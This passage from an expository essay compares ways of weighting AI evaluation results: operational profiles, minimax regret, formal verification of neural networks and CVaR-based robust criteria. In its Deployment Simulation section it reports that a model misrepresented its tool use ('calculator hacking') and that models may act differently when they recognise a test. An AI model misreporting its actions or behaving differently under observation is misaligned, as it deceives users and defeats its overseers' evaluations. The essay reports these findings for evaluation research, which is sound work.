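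Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after every "yes". But if the player says "yes" in the thirteenth round, the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. Legg and Hutter consider "yes" the intelligent answer even in that round, because the player has seen no hint of the exception. This is a reasonable way to judge whether an agent learns from experience, but it is much less useful to someone concerned about rare exceptions, because each exception makes an environment longer to describe and so reduces its weight.

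The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on a *reference machine*. Any such machine can simulate any other, so changing the machine lengthens programs by at most a fixed number of bits. *Universal Intelligence* treats this as a minor issue because the number is small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves a program's weight, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

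Hutter himself later helped to show how much this matters. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the resulting measure of intelligence "entirely subjective". Their argument uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for a given reference machine. One of their proofs goes as follows:

1. Note the first action that AIXI takes.
2. Construct an environment that gives no reward ever again to an agent that takes this action, and full reward forever to an agent that takes any other.
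3. Give this environment 99.9% of the weight, and share the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the original proportions.

Every environment still has some weight, so the new weighting is as admissible as the old one. Yet AIXI now scores at most 0.1%, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 99.9%. Under other weights, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so every comparison between agents depends on the weights.

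Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines behind these weightings are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt was to find a stable average over all machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, but no such average exists. Another option is to require that a natural machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

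Dominitz and Manski object, more basically, that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. If they are right, simplicity weights cannot predict how often a deployed system will fail, though such weights might still help define what it means to learn well.

### Weighting by use

Software engineers faced a more practical version of the same problem when they had to define reliability for programs with too many possible inputs to test. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives a statistical definition. After enough testing, an engineer can say with a stated confidence that a program has at least a 99.5% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing. Such a statement makes sense only for a particular *operational profile*, the software engineers' term for a deployment distribution.

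A program's failure rate therefore depends on its usage profile. Suppose a telephone system mishandles 1% of fax calls and nothing else. If 17% of its calls are faxes, it fails on 0.17% of calls. The same software fails on 1% of calls in an office that receives only faxes, and never fails in an office that receives none. The density-ratio bound described earlier limits how far the rate can rise when the profile changes.

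Before testing, engineers using the method must decide what counts as a significant failure, define the operational profile, and set a target failure rate. They then choose test cases in proportion to use, record how long the program runs between failures, and keep testing until the results meet the target at the required confidence.

John Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, allocates test cases for a call-forwarding service, adapted from a real AT&T project, according to how often each operation is used. Fax calls made up 17% of use, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases. An operation with a share of 0.01% would receive a twentieth of a test case, which in practice usually means none. To address this problem, Musa adjusted the frequencies to give critical operations more testing. He also argued that teams can usually estimate the frequencies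 from an earlier release, a similar product or the business plan, and that rough estimates are much better than none.

### Weighting by harm

Musa's adjustment for critical operations is a step towards weighting failures by severity. He also proposed target failure rates for different levels of harm, reproduced in a software course at the Rochester Institute of Technology. The target is one failure per 1,000 hours of operation for failures that cost $1,000, one per million hours for failures that kill one or two people or cost about $1 million, and one per billion hours (about 114,000 years) for failures that kill hundreds or cost more than $1 billion.

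Multiplying cost by frequency gives about one dollar of expected harm per hour in each case. The scale treats a thousand failures that cost $1,000 each as equivalent to one that costs $1 million. Some people would reject that equivalence, especially where lives are involved, but the scale at least makes it explicit. A plain failure rate also weights harm, because it counts every failure as equally bad.

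Severity weights are hard to apply because people disagree about how bad an outcome is, and because the worst outcomes usually have the least data. An evaluator can sometimes avoid the disagreement by finding how severe an outcome must be for the ranking to change, as with the factor of 20 for systems C and D. The lack of data remains a problem, because a large weight on a task is of little use without a good estimate of the loss there.

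### Testing frequency weights against hard prompts

AI developers have often tested safety with prompts chosen for their difficulty. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared this approach with one based on ordinary traffic. Their method, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of messages from recent conversations with an existing model, keep everything up to the user's message, and remove what came after.
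2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated grader to check each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using tools.
4. Treat the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast, and compare it with real traffic after release.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour and analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For comparison, they used "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They had these prompts for nine categories and three changes of model, which made 27 comparisons.

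| Test | Deployment Simulation | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, all 27 comparisons | 20 right | Challenging Prompts: 16 right |
| Direction of change, 13 cases that shifted at least 1.5-fold | 12 right (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 right (54%) |
| GPT-5.4 rates, all 20 categories | closer in 11 | Assuming no change: closer in 9 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, 11 categories that shifted at least 1.5-fold | closer in 8 | Assuming no change: closer in 3 |

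The 92% is encouraging, but it rests on 13 cases, nine of them from retrospective studies of earlier releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremist content, where the hard prompts produced no unsafe replies from any model and so could not show a change.

Deployment Simulation was closer than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where rates had shifted a lot, though a developer cannot know in advance which categories those will be.

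The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a closer forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly. The weights were therefore roughly right, but the model behaved differently in the simulation.

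The median error in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was much smaller, at 1.5-fold. Errors also varied with the source of the conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI traffic.

Realistic conversations are also less likely to be recognised as tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated traffic as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. This suggests that benchmark prompts can be very different from ordinary use.

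Weighting a score by frequency still leaves very rare failures undetected. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues put the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at 0.00286% of replies, or about 20 expected cases, assuming that their audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. System C's failures on the rare kind of request would make up 0.005% of its traffic, which is above the threshold. If a system failed a quarter of those requests, its failures would fall below the threshold. OpenAI therefore continues to use hard prompts for rare but severe risks.

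### Why neither kind of test can replace the other

To predict how many failures users will see, we need both the loss on each task and the task's weight. Testing on hard prompts can measure the loss but not the weight. If system C fails half of a set of rare requests, users could see 50 failures a month or 5,000, depending on whether they send 100 such requests a month or 10,000.

A frequency-weighted average, by contrast, cannot reveal a high failure rate on a rare kind of request, as with assistants A and B. The raw results help little, because a random sample of 10,000 requests contains only about one of the rare kind. With 100 examples written to test that kind of request, an evaluator could place C's failure rate between roughly 40% and 60%, provided the examples resemble what users send.

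Evaluators can run both tests, but they have to keep the results separate or correct for the extra rare items. Suppose a benchmark combines 10,000 common requests with 100 rare ones. System C would fail about 60 of the 10,100, or 0.59%, and system D about 20, or 0.20%. D would score better on this benchmark, but C would have scored better if the designers had included only ten rare requests. If the designers published a separate failure rate for each kind of request, readers could apply the weights that fit their own question.

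## Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

An evaluator who has a separate failure rate for each kind of request still needs a way to choose between systems. Two classical rules do this without weights by considering only the worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald developed *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the best guaranteed result, in work published between 1939 and 1950. In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret*, the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best achievable result is smallest.

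Let L(s, t) be the loss of system s on task t, and let L*(t) be the lowest loss that any available system could achieve there. Over a stated set of tasks:

worst-case loss of s = the largest value of L(s, t)

worst-case regret of s = the largest value of L(s, t) − L*(t)

Wald's rule selects the system with the lowest worst-case loss, and Savage's selects the one with the lowest worst-case regret. (Wald's rule is also called "maximin" because, when stated in gains, it maximizes the minimum gain.) If perfect performance were possible on every task, the lowest achievable loss, L*, would always be zero, and the two rules would always select the same system.

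### When one task is impossible

The rules lead to different choices when a task is hard for everyone, such as the scan too blurred for any expert to read. The figures below are hypothetical failure rates.

| Task | Best achievable | System E | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | 0% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Answering a medical question | 5% | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| Diagnosing from a blurred scan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
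| Worst-case loss | | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Worst-case regret (percentage points) | | 5 | 10 | 55 |

Maximin ties the three systems, and it would also tie E with a system that failed at everything. Regret on the scan is zero for all of them, so the ranking by worst-case regret depends on the tasks where a better system could have helped, and E ranks first.

A task can cause this problem without being impossible. Suppose the best possible system misreads 90% of scans but does every other task perfectly. System A also misreads 90% of scans, and it fails 85% of the time on every other task. System B misreads 91% of scans and makes no other mistakes. System A has the lower worst-case loss, but its worst-case regret is 85 percentage points, while System B's is one.

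Zero regret does not make a task safe, because a wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much when nobody could have done better. Regret also depends on what else the systems could have done. If an assistant could decline to read the scan and refer the patient to a clinic, at a loss of 20%, then E, F and G would each have a regret of 80 points. An evaluator who doesn't count refusal as an option will miss this.

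Adding an option can reverse the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose system P fails 20% of coding requests and 50% of medical ones, while Q fails 50% and 30%. If these are the only options, P has a worst-case regret of 20 points and Q of 30, so Savage's rule favours P. Adding a specialist that fails every coding request and no medical ones raises P's worst-case regret to 50 points but leaves Q's at 30. The rule now favours Q over P, although neither has changed. Fixing L* in advance avoids the reversal, but someone must then estimate how well the best possible system could do. Developers who use minimax regret as a training objective face the same difficulty.

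### An average with an opponent's weights

For a single finished system, the worst-case loss is itself a weighted average of its losses across tasks. An opponent choosing the weights to maximize the average loss would put all the weight on the system's worst task.

Choosing a system is more complicated because the opponent can respond to the choice. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 covers this case when there are finitely many systems and tasks and the chooser may pick a system at random for each request. The opponent knows the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. The theorem shows that the lowest worst-case loss the chooser can guarantee equals the lowest average loss the chooser can reach after the opponent has announced the least favourable weights.

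For example, system M fails 10% of coding requests and 50% of medical ones, and system N fails 40% and 20%. Used alone, M has a worst-case loss of 50% and N has one of 40%. A chooser who sends each request to M with probability one third and to N with probability two thirds fails 30% of each kind, and no other mixture guarantees a lower failure rate. If the opponent goes first and puts half the weight on each kind, M and N both average 30%, so the chooser cannot do better. Any other weights would help the chooser. With 70% of the weight on coding, M averages 22%.

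Both calculations give 30%. Without randomization they would differ, because the chooser could guarantee only 40%. The theorem also holds for regret, which is loss minus a fixed number for each task, but the best mixture may change. M's regrets are 0 and 30 points and N's are 30 and 0, so an even split is now best and guarantees a regret of at most 15 points.

The best worst-case guarantee is therefore the best average under the least favourable weights, which may be very different from the weights in real traffic. If 99% of requests were about coding, M alone would fail 10.4% of all requests, while the one-third mixture would still fail 30%.

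### The case for worst-case criteria in safety

The argument for judging safety by the worst case has four premises:

1. Some failures are so harmful that good performance elsewhere cannot make up for them.
2. Nobody knows how often the tasks that lead to such failures will arise.
3. An evaluator can list or describe the tasks that matter.
4. Protection on the worst task is worth what it costs on the others.

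If all four assumptions hold, a system's loss on its worst task is a better guide to its safety than its average loss, but each assumption is open to dispute.

Defenders of expected-utility theory say that disasters can be handled by the same rule as other outcomes. The rule multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results, so a rare disaster counts for a lot if its loss is large enough. Savage himself published axioms in 1954 under which a rational person acts as if maximizing expected utility, using personal probabilities instead of known ones. Suppose a failure costs $10 million and a safeguard against it costs ten cents a request. The safeguard is worth buying if the failure would otherwise happen more than once in 100 million requests.

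The expected-utility calculation works when someone can tell whether the probability of harm is above or below the threshold. If experts' estimates run from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, the expected harm runs from $100 a request down to one cent. We could average the estimates, but giving the highest one even a 1% chance of being right adds $1 to the expected harm, which outweighs nearly everything else in the total. This doesn't refute expected utility as a theory, but in such cases the calculation adds little to the guess that went into it.

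An evaluator may not know whether a request will arrive once in ten thousand times or once in a million, but a particular string of 200 random characters will never arrive by chance. Maximin treats that string the same as an everyday question, which makes little sense if no user would send it and no attacker would want it. The evaluator should leave such inputs out of the set. But an input shouldn't be left out just because it looks strange or has been rare so far. People who want to get round an assistant's safeguards try strange strings on purpose and share the ones that work, so past traffic is a poor guide to next month's. A service with a billion requests a day would also receive even a one-in-a-trillion request about once in three years.

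A worst-case figure means little without the set of tasks it covers, and someone has to choose that set. Assistant B's worst-case loss is 0.09% over drafting, coding and medical questions, but 100% once the set includes the rare requests. An average is far less sensitive to such additions. Still, deciding whether a task belongs in the set takes less information than giving it an exact weight, as an average requires. Outsiders can also inspect a published set and point out what it lacks, though neither advantage helps with a task that nobody has thought of.

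Protection against the worst case can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists results for image classifiers trained to give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. The same design trained for changes four times as large classified 57.2% correctly.

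A developer can set a ceiling on the loss for only a short list of dangerous tasks, and then choose the system with the best average among those that meet it. In the earlier comparison of systems C and D, a 1% ceiling on the failure rate for the rare kind of request would rule out C. Choosing D would mean about 1,000 extra failures per million common requests, which many developers would accept if the rare failures were bad enough.

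### Proving a worst-case claim

One failure is enough to show that a worst case is bad. Showing that it is good takes a proof, unless the tester can try every input. *Formal verification* of a neural network supplies such proofs for some networks, working from their exact parameters:

1. The user describes a region of inputs, such as every image in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 1/255, and a property of the output, such as "the label stays the same".
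2. The verifier, a computer program, searches the region for a counterexample.
3. If it finds none, it computes a range for each neuron that is sure to contain every value the neuron can take in that region. It works through the network layer by layer until it has ranges for the outputs.
4. If those ranges satisfy the property, the proof is complete. If they are too wide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation.

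A small network shows why splitting the input range helps. It takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove this. But ReLU(x) is zero when x ≤ 0, and ReLU(−x) is zero when x ≥ 0, so the output is at most 1 in each half of the range.

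Two cases were enough to settle infinitely many inputs, but each additional ReLU neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of these neurons might in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers calculate tight ranges that make most of the splits unnecessary.

### What verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for these programs. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026, a correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points and an incorrect answer lost 150. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

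| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems the winner settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys a rule over a range of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state of a bounded space | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |
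| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Label stays correct throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |

Some of the problems on the aircraft networks originally took days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each.

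A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, yet the winner had far more difficulty with the transformers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the benchmark's designers had removed transformer problems that a simple method could easily solve. But they had also cut the networks to two or three layers to make them manageable. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. There is reason to be cautious about that result, because the designers had also removed most problems with counterexamples, which could have exposed a false proof. The organizers penalized ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

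Most of the image results are worst-case claims about a small region around one photograph. To describe a whole classifier, researchers use *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the network is right and a verifier proves that it stays right throughout the region around the image. The classifier with 83.5% ordinary accuracy had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. Certified accuracy is still an average over test images, so the classifier could fail every time on a kind of photograph that the test set lacks. The aircraft and control networks largely avoid this problem because they have only two to six inputs and one proof can cover a wide range of states.

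Proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. The competition's organizers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed program, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a conclusion very close to the boundary may not hold for the network as it runs. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

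### Why "never gives dangerous help" is out of reach

The sentence classifiers come closest to the guarantee people want from an assistant. One is meant to detect users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. The benchmark's designers took sentences that the classifier should flag, generated paraphrases of each, and used a language model to turn them into points in a 30-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest box around each group of points. The winner proved the label was correct throughout 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

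Some of those counterexamples may not match any real sentence, because a box also contains points that none of the paraphrases occupy. A proof covers only the wordings that fall inside the box. It also applies only to a small filter, so it doesn't cover what the language model behind the filter would write.

A proof that an assistant never gives dangerous help would have to cover every prompt. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that the numbers of possible prompts and replies grow exponentially with length, so a verifier that can only query the model may have to try an unmanageable number of prompts. A verifier that can inspect the network may do better, but it needs a compact description of the inputs, such as "no pixel changes by more than 1/255". Nobody has an equivalent for requests for dangerous help, which can come in any language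 or be spread over several innocent-looking questions.

Dangerous help has no formal definition either. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone in crisis. A developer could use a classifier as a stand-in for a definition and try to prove that no reply triggers it, but the classifier's mistakes would carry over to the guarantee.

Even if the property were stated precisely, current verifiers could not handle the full model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied language models including GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is slightly smaller than VGG16. They write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they worked on one layer at a time. For each layer, they bounded how far a simplified, more interpretable network could depart from the original when words were replaced with synonyms. Such results can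 be chained together only if the outputs of each block of layers fit inside the region that the next proof covers. At layer 6, that region was still about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also gives bounds for attention (the mechanism that combines information from different words) in GPT-2's first two layers.

Some desirable properties of a model cannot be proved because they are false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed 21% of the time, so no verifier could prove that such substitutions never change the prediction.

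Agarwal and colleagues propose approximating a model that is too large to analyse directly with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that standard algorithms can analyse. They do this for a one-layer transformer and offer a statistical test of whether a model and an automaton produce nearly the same distribution of text. Two nearly identical distributions can still differ in rare failures. If the differences in probability, added up over all possible texts, come to 1%, replies that the automaton never produces could still make up 0.5% of the model's output, or 5,000 in a million.

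Advances in automated proof help most where someone can write down the property to be proved. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how language models now propose proofs about ordinary software while a separate checker rejects the wrong ones, so a bad proposal wastes only time and computing power. For an AI assistant, this makes it easier to prove properties of the program around the model, for example that the program cannot delete a file until a backup exists. Such a guarantee can hold whatever text the model produces.

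## Distributionally robust criteria between the average and the worst case

An evaluator often knows roughly what a system's traffic will look like, but not the exact weights. The distributionally robust criterion uses the rough weights as a starting point and takes the worst average over an ambiguity set of task distributions:

robust loss = the largest value of q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₖLₖ, over all weights q₁ to qₖ in the ambiguity set

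As with the worst-case criterion, one can imagine an opponent who picks the task weights, but here the opponent must choose them from the set of allowed distributions. The criterion reduces to the average when the set contains a single distribution and to the worst case when it contains all of them.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a retailer should order when it knows only the mean and variance of demand. They connect it with *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown odds. For example, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with the same colours in unknown proportions. Ambiguity aversion is a reason to guard against unknown weights, but it doesn't determine which ambiguity set to use.

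### Choosing the ambiguity set

Scarf's set contained every distribution with the right mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so such a set always includes some implausible ones. Many researchers now use a *ball* instead, which contains all distributions within a certain distance, or radius, of a reference distribution such as the observed traffic.

In a *divergence ball*, distance is how much the task weights change. The simplest version uses total variation, the share of the weight that must move between tasks. Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergence count large relative changes more heavily. If the rare requests in the running example grew from 0.01% of traffic to 1%, the total variation would be about 0.01, the KL divergence about 0.04 and the chi-squared divergence about 1. A radius therefore means little unless one knows which distance it uses.

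A KL ball also leaves out any distribution that gives weight to a task missing from the reference distribution, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out. No KL ball around the earlier benchmark of half drafting and half coding, however large, contains a distribution with medical questions.

A *Wasserstein ball* can include tasks missing from the sample. The evaluator decides how far apart any two tasks are, and moving weight from one to the other counts against the ball's radius by the weight times the distance. If medical questions are one unit away from coding requests, a ball of radius 0.1 includes distributions in which 10% of the requests have changed from coding to medical questions. An assistant that always gets medical questions wrong would have a robust loss of at least 10%, but the evaluator would still have to test it on them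 to find that out. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero gives the average over the sample, and a radius as large as the greatest distance between any two cases gives the worst case.

The distances are hard to choose. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that they may not match what people regard as similar. In the earlier question about the dose of a medicine, replacing "adult" with "child" is a small change by most measures of wording, but it changes the correct answer.

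The evaluator can also name groups of tasks and let the opponent mix them in any proportions. The robust loss is then the loss of the worst group. But each group's loss is still an average, so poor performance on a rare task within the group can have little effect on it.

The table applies several sets to assistants A and B, which both fail 0.1% of requests on average.

| What the opponent may do | Robust loss, A | Robust loss, B |
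|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mix three groups, with the rare requests counted as medical | 0.1% | 0.29% |
| Raise the weight of any kind of request up to 100-fold | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| Move up to 1% of the total weight | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| Mix all four kinds of request | 0.1% | 100% |

A's robust loss hardly changes with the choice of set, because A doesn't fail much more often on any kind of request than it does on average. B's robust loss can take almost any value, depending on the set.

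### Conditional value at risk

Letting the opponent raise any task's weight up to 100-fold gives the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at the 1% level. CVaR at level α is the average loss over the worst tasks, taken in order from the worst until they make up a share α of the total weight (splitting the last one if necessary).

CVaR takes account of how large the losses in the tail are, while *value at risk* is only the loss at the tail's boundary. At the 1% level, B's value at risk is about 0.09%, and it would be the same whether B failed all the rare requests or none of them.

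*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a second formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR at level α = the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t + (1/α) × the average of max(L − t, 0)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can be calculated by choosing a threshold t, averaging the losses in excess of t over all requests, dividing by the tail level, and adding t. The best threshold, which makes the result as small as possible, is the value at risk. Suppose an assistant fails every rare request and nothing else, rare requests are 0.01% of the total, and each failure counts as a loss of 1. At the 1% level, the best t is zero, the average excess loss is 0.01%, and dividing by 1% gives a CVaR of 1%. This formula is convenient for training and estimation because it needs only ordinary averages.

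The opponent's version, known as the *dual form*, equivalently defines CVaR at level α as the largest average loss over all distributions that multiply no task's weight by more than 1/α. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) gives the opponent's best strategy, which is to multiply the weight of every task with a loss above the boundary by 1/α and set the weight of every task below it to zero. In the example, the rare requests grow to 1% of the total and the other 99% goes to requests that never fail, so the average loss is again 1%.

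These distributions correspond to subpopulations. If a group of users sends 1% of all requests, any kind of request is at most 100 times as common in that group as overall. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) therefore describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. They also note that the robust loss over a divergence ball is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

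### What a certified CVaR covers

If CVaR at level α is at most C, then the mean loss of any subpopulation with a weight of at least α is also at most C, because the opponent could have chosen that subpopulation.

For a smaller subpopulation, with weight p and mean loss L, one can add other requests until the combined group has weight α. No loss is negative, so the combined group's mean loss is at least p × L/α. It is also at most C, which gives:

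L ≤ (α/p) × C

When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and this bound becomes the earlier e/p bound. The next table compares the certified average of 0.1% with a certified CVaR of 5% at the 1% level.

| Weight of the group | Ceiling from the average | Ceiling from CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 4.99% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1,000% | 500% |

The CVaR certificate improves on the average only for groups that make up less than 2% of traffic, and it still sets no useful limit for the rare requests. An average of 0.1% already guarantees that CVaR at the 1% level is at most 10%, and the certificate only halves that bound.

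A certificate at the 0.01% level would be more useful. If CVaR at that level were at most 10%, no kind of request with a weight of at least 0.01% could fail more than 10% of the time. Assistant A would meet this limit, with a CVaR of about 0.1%, even though its average is far too high for the e/p bound to guarantee this. The level has to match the size of the smallest group that matters.

### Finding weak groups in finished models

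*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses CVaR to evaluate trained models. The user chooses attributes, such as age or region, and a second model learns to predict the loss from them. The method then takes the CVaR of the predicted losses, with a correction for prediction errors. The user can also set a maximum acceptable loss and look for the smallest group size at which the model meets it. For assistant B and a maximum of 5%, that size is about 0.2% of traffic.

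One test concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. In data on 4,788 patients, a simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives on average and in the tail. All four models did much worse in the tail than on average, and the loss for the worst 5% of patients was as much as six times the average.

In another test, CVaR favoured a different model from the average. Four classifiers sorted satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, and each was right about 60% of the time on images taken up to 2013. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, had the lowest worst-group loss. The CLIP model was right 56% of the time on images from 2016 to 2018, compared with 51% to 53% for the others, and 38% of the time on images from Africa, compared with 31% to 33%. Earlier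 work had already shown that CLIP copes well with unfamiliar images, so the test mainly shows that CVaR can detect this from older data.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied CVaR to eleven language models, all from 2025 or earlier. The models answered 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three judge models scored the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The main measure was the mean harm score over each model's worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

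Ranking the models by CVaR gave the same order as ranking them by average, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed places. Claude had a slightly better average (0.449 against 0.463, where lower is better), but Gemini did slightly better in the tail (3.50 against 3.78). The tail measure therefore added little to the ranking in this case. Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into broad risk tiers, because the data cannot separate some closely ranked models.

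### Training against the worst distribution

The same criteria can serve as training objectives. Robust training alternates between giving more weight to the examples or groups on which the model does badly and adjusting the model to reduce the reweighted loss. The best-known experiments, from 2018 and 2019, used small models, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

Duchi and Namkoong wanted classifiers that work well for minority groups that are not labelled in the data. They took 60,000 images of handwritten digits, replaced up to 10% of them with typed digits, and gave the classifier no labels showing which images were typed. The robust version used a chi-squared ball. The table gives error rates on typed digits.

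| Typed share of training data | All digits, ordinary | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ordinary | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

Robust training nearly halved the error on typed nines when 1% of the training digits were typed, and it added at most 0.2 percentage points to the error on handwritten digits. But adding typed digits helped more. When 0.1% of the training digits were typed, robust training cut the overall error from 12.14% to 10.40%, while ordinary training with ten times as many typed digits cut it to 6.01%. Robust training with a chi-squared ball can only reweight examples already in the training set. When that set had no typed digits, the results were mixed, and the error on typed sixes rose from 35.6%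 to 38.4%.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when a system serves some users badly and they leave. Their group then supplies less data, so the next model serves it worse and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that if every group makes up at least a share α of users, the robust loss over a chi-squared ball of radius (1/α − 1)² is an upper bound on every group's loss. This robust loss can be computed without knowing who belongs to which group.

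The researchers tested the method on text completion, using 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand paid participants copied out tweets with the help of one of ten systems and then rated it. The researchers used these ratings to simulate how the user base would change over time. With robust training, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay rose from 70% to 85%, with a slight drop for the majority. Since the researchers assigned the dialects to participants, the ratings do not necessarily reflect how speakers of each dialect would respond.

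Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to minimise the loss on whichever labelled group had the highest loss. In one dataset, waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land, so a classifier could do well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

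| Task | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group-robust, worst group | Group-robust with early stopping, average | Group-robust with early stopping, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 82.5% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

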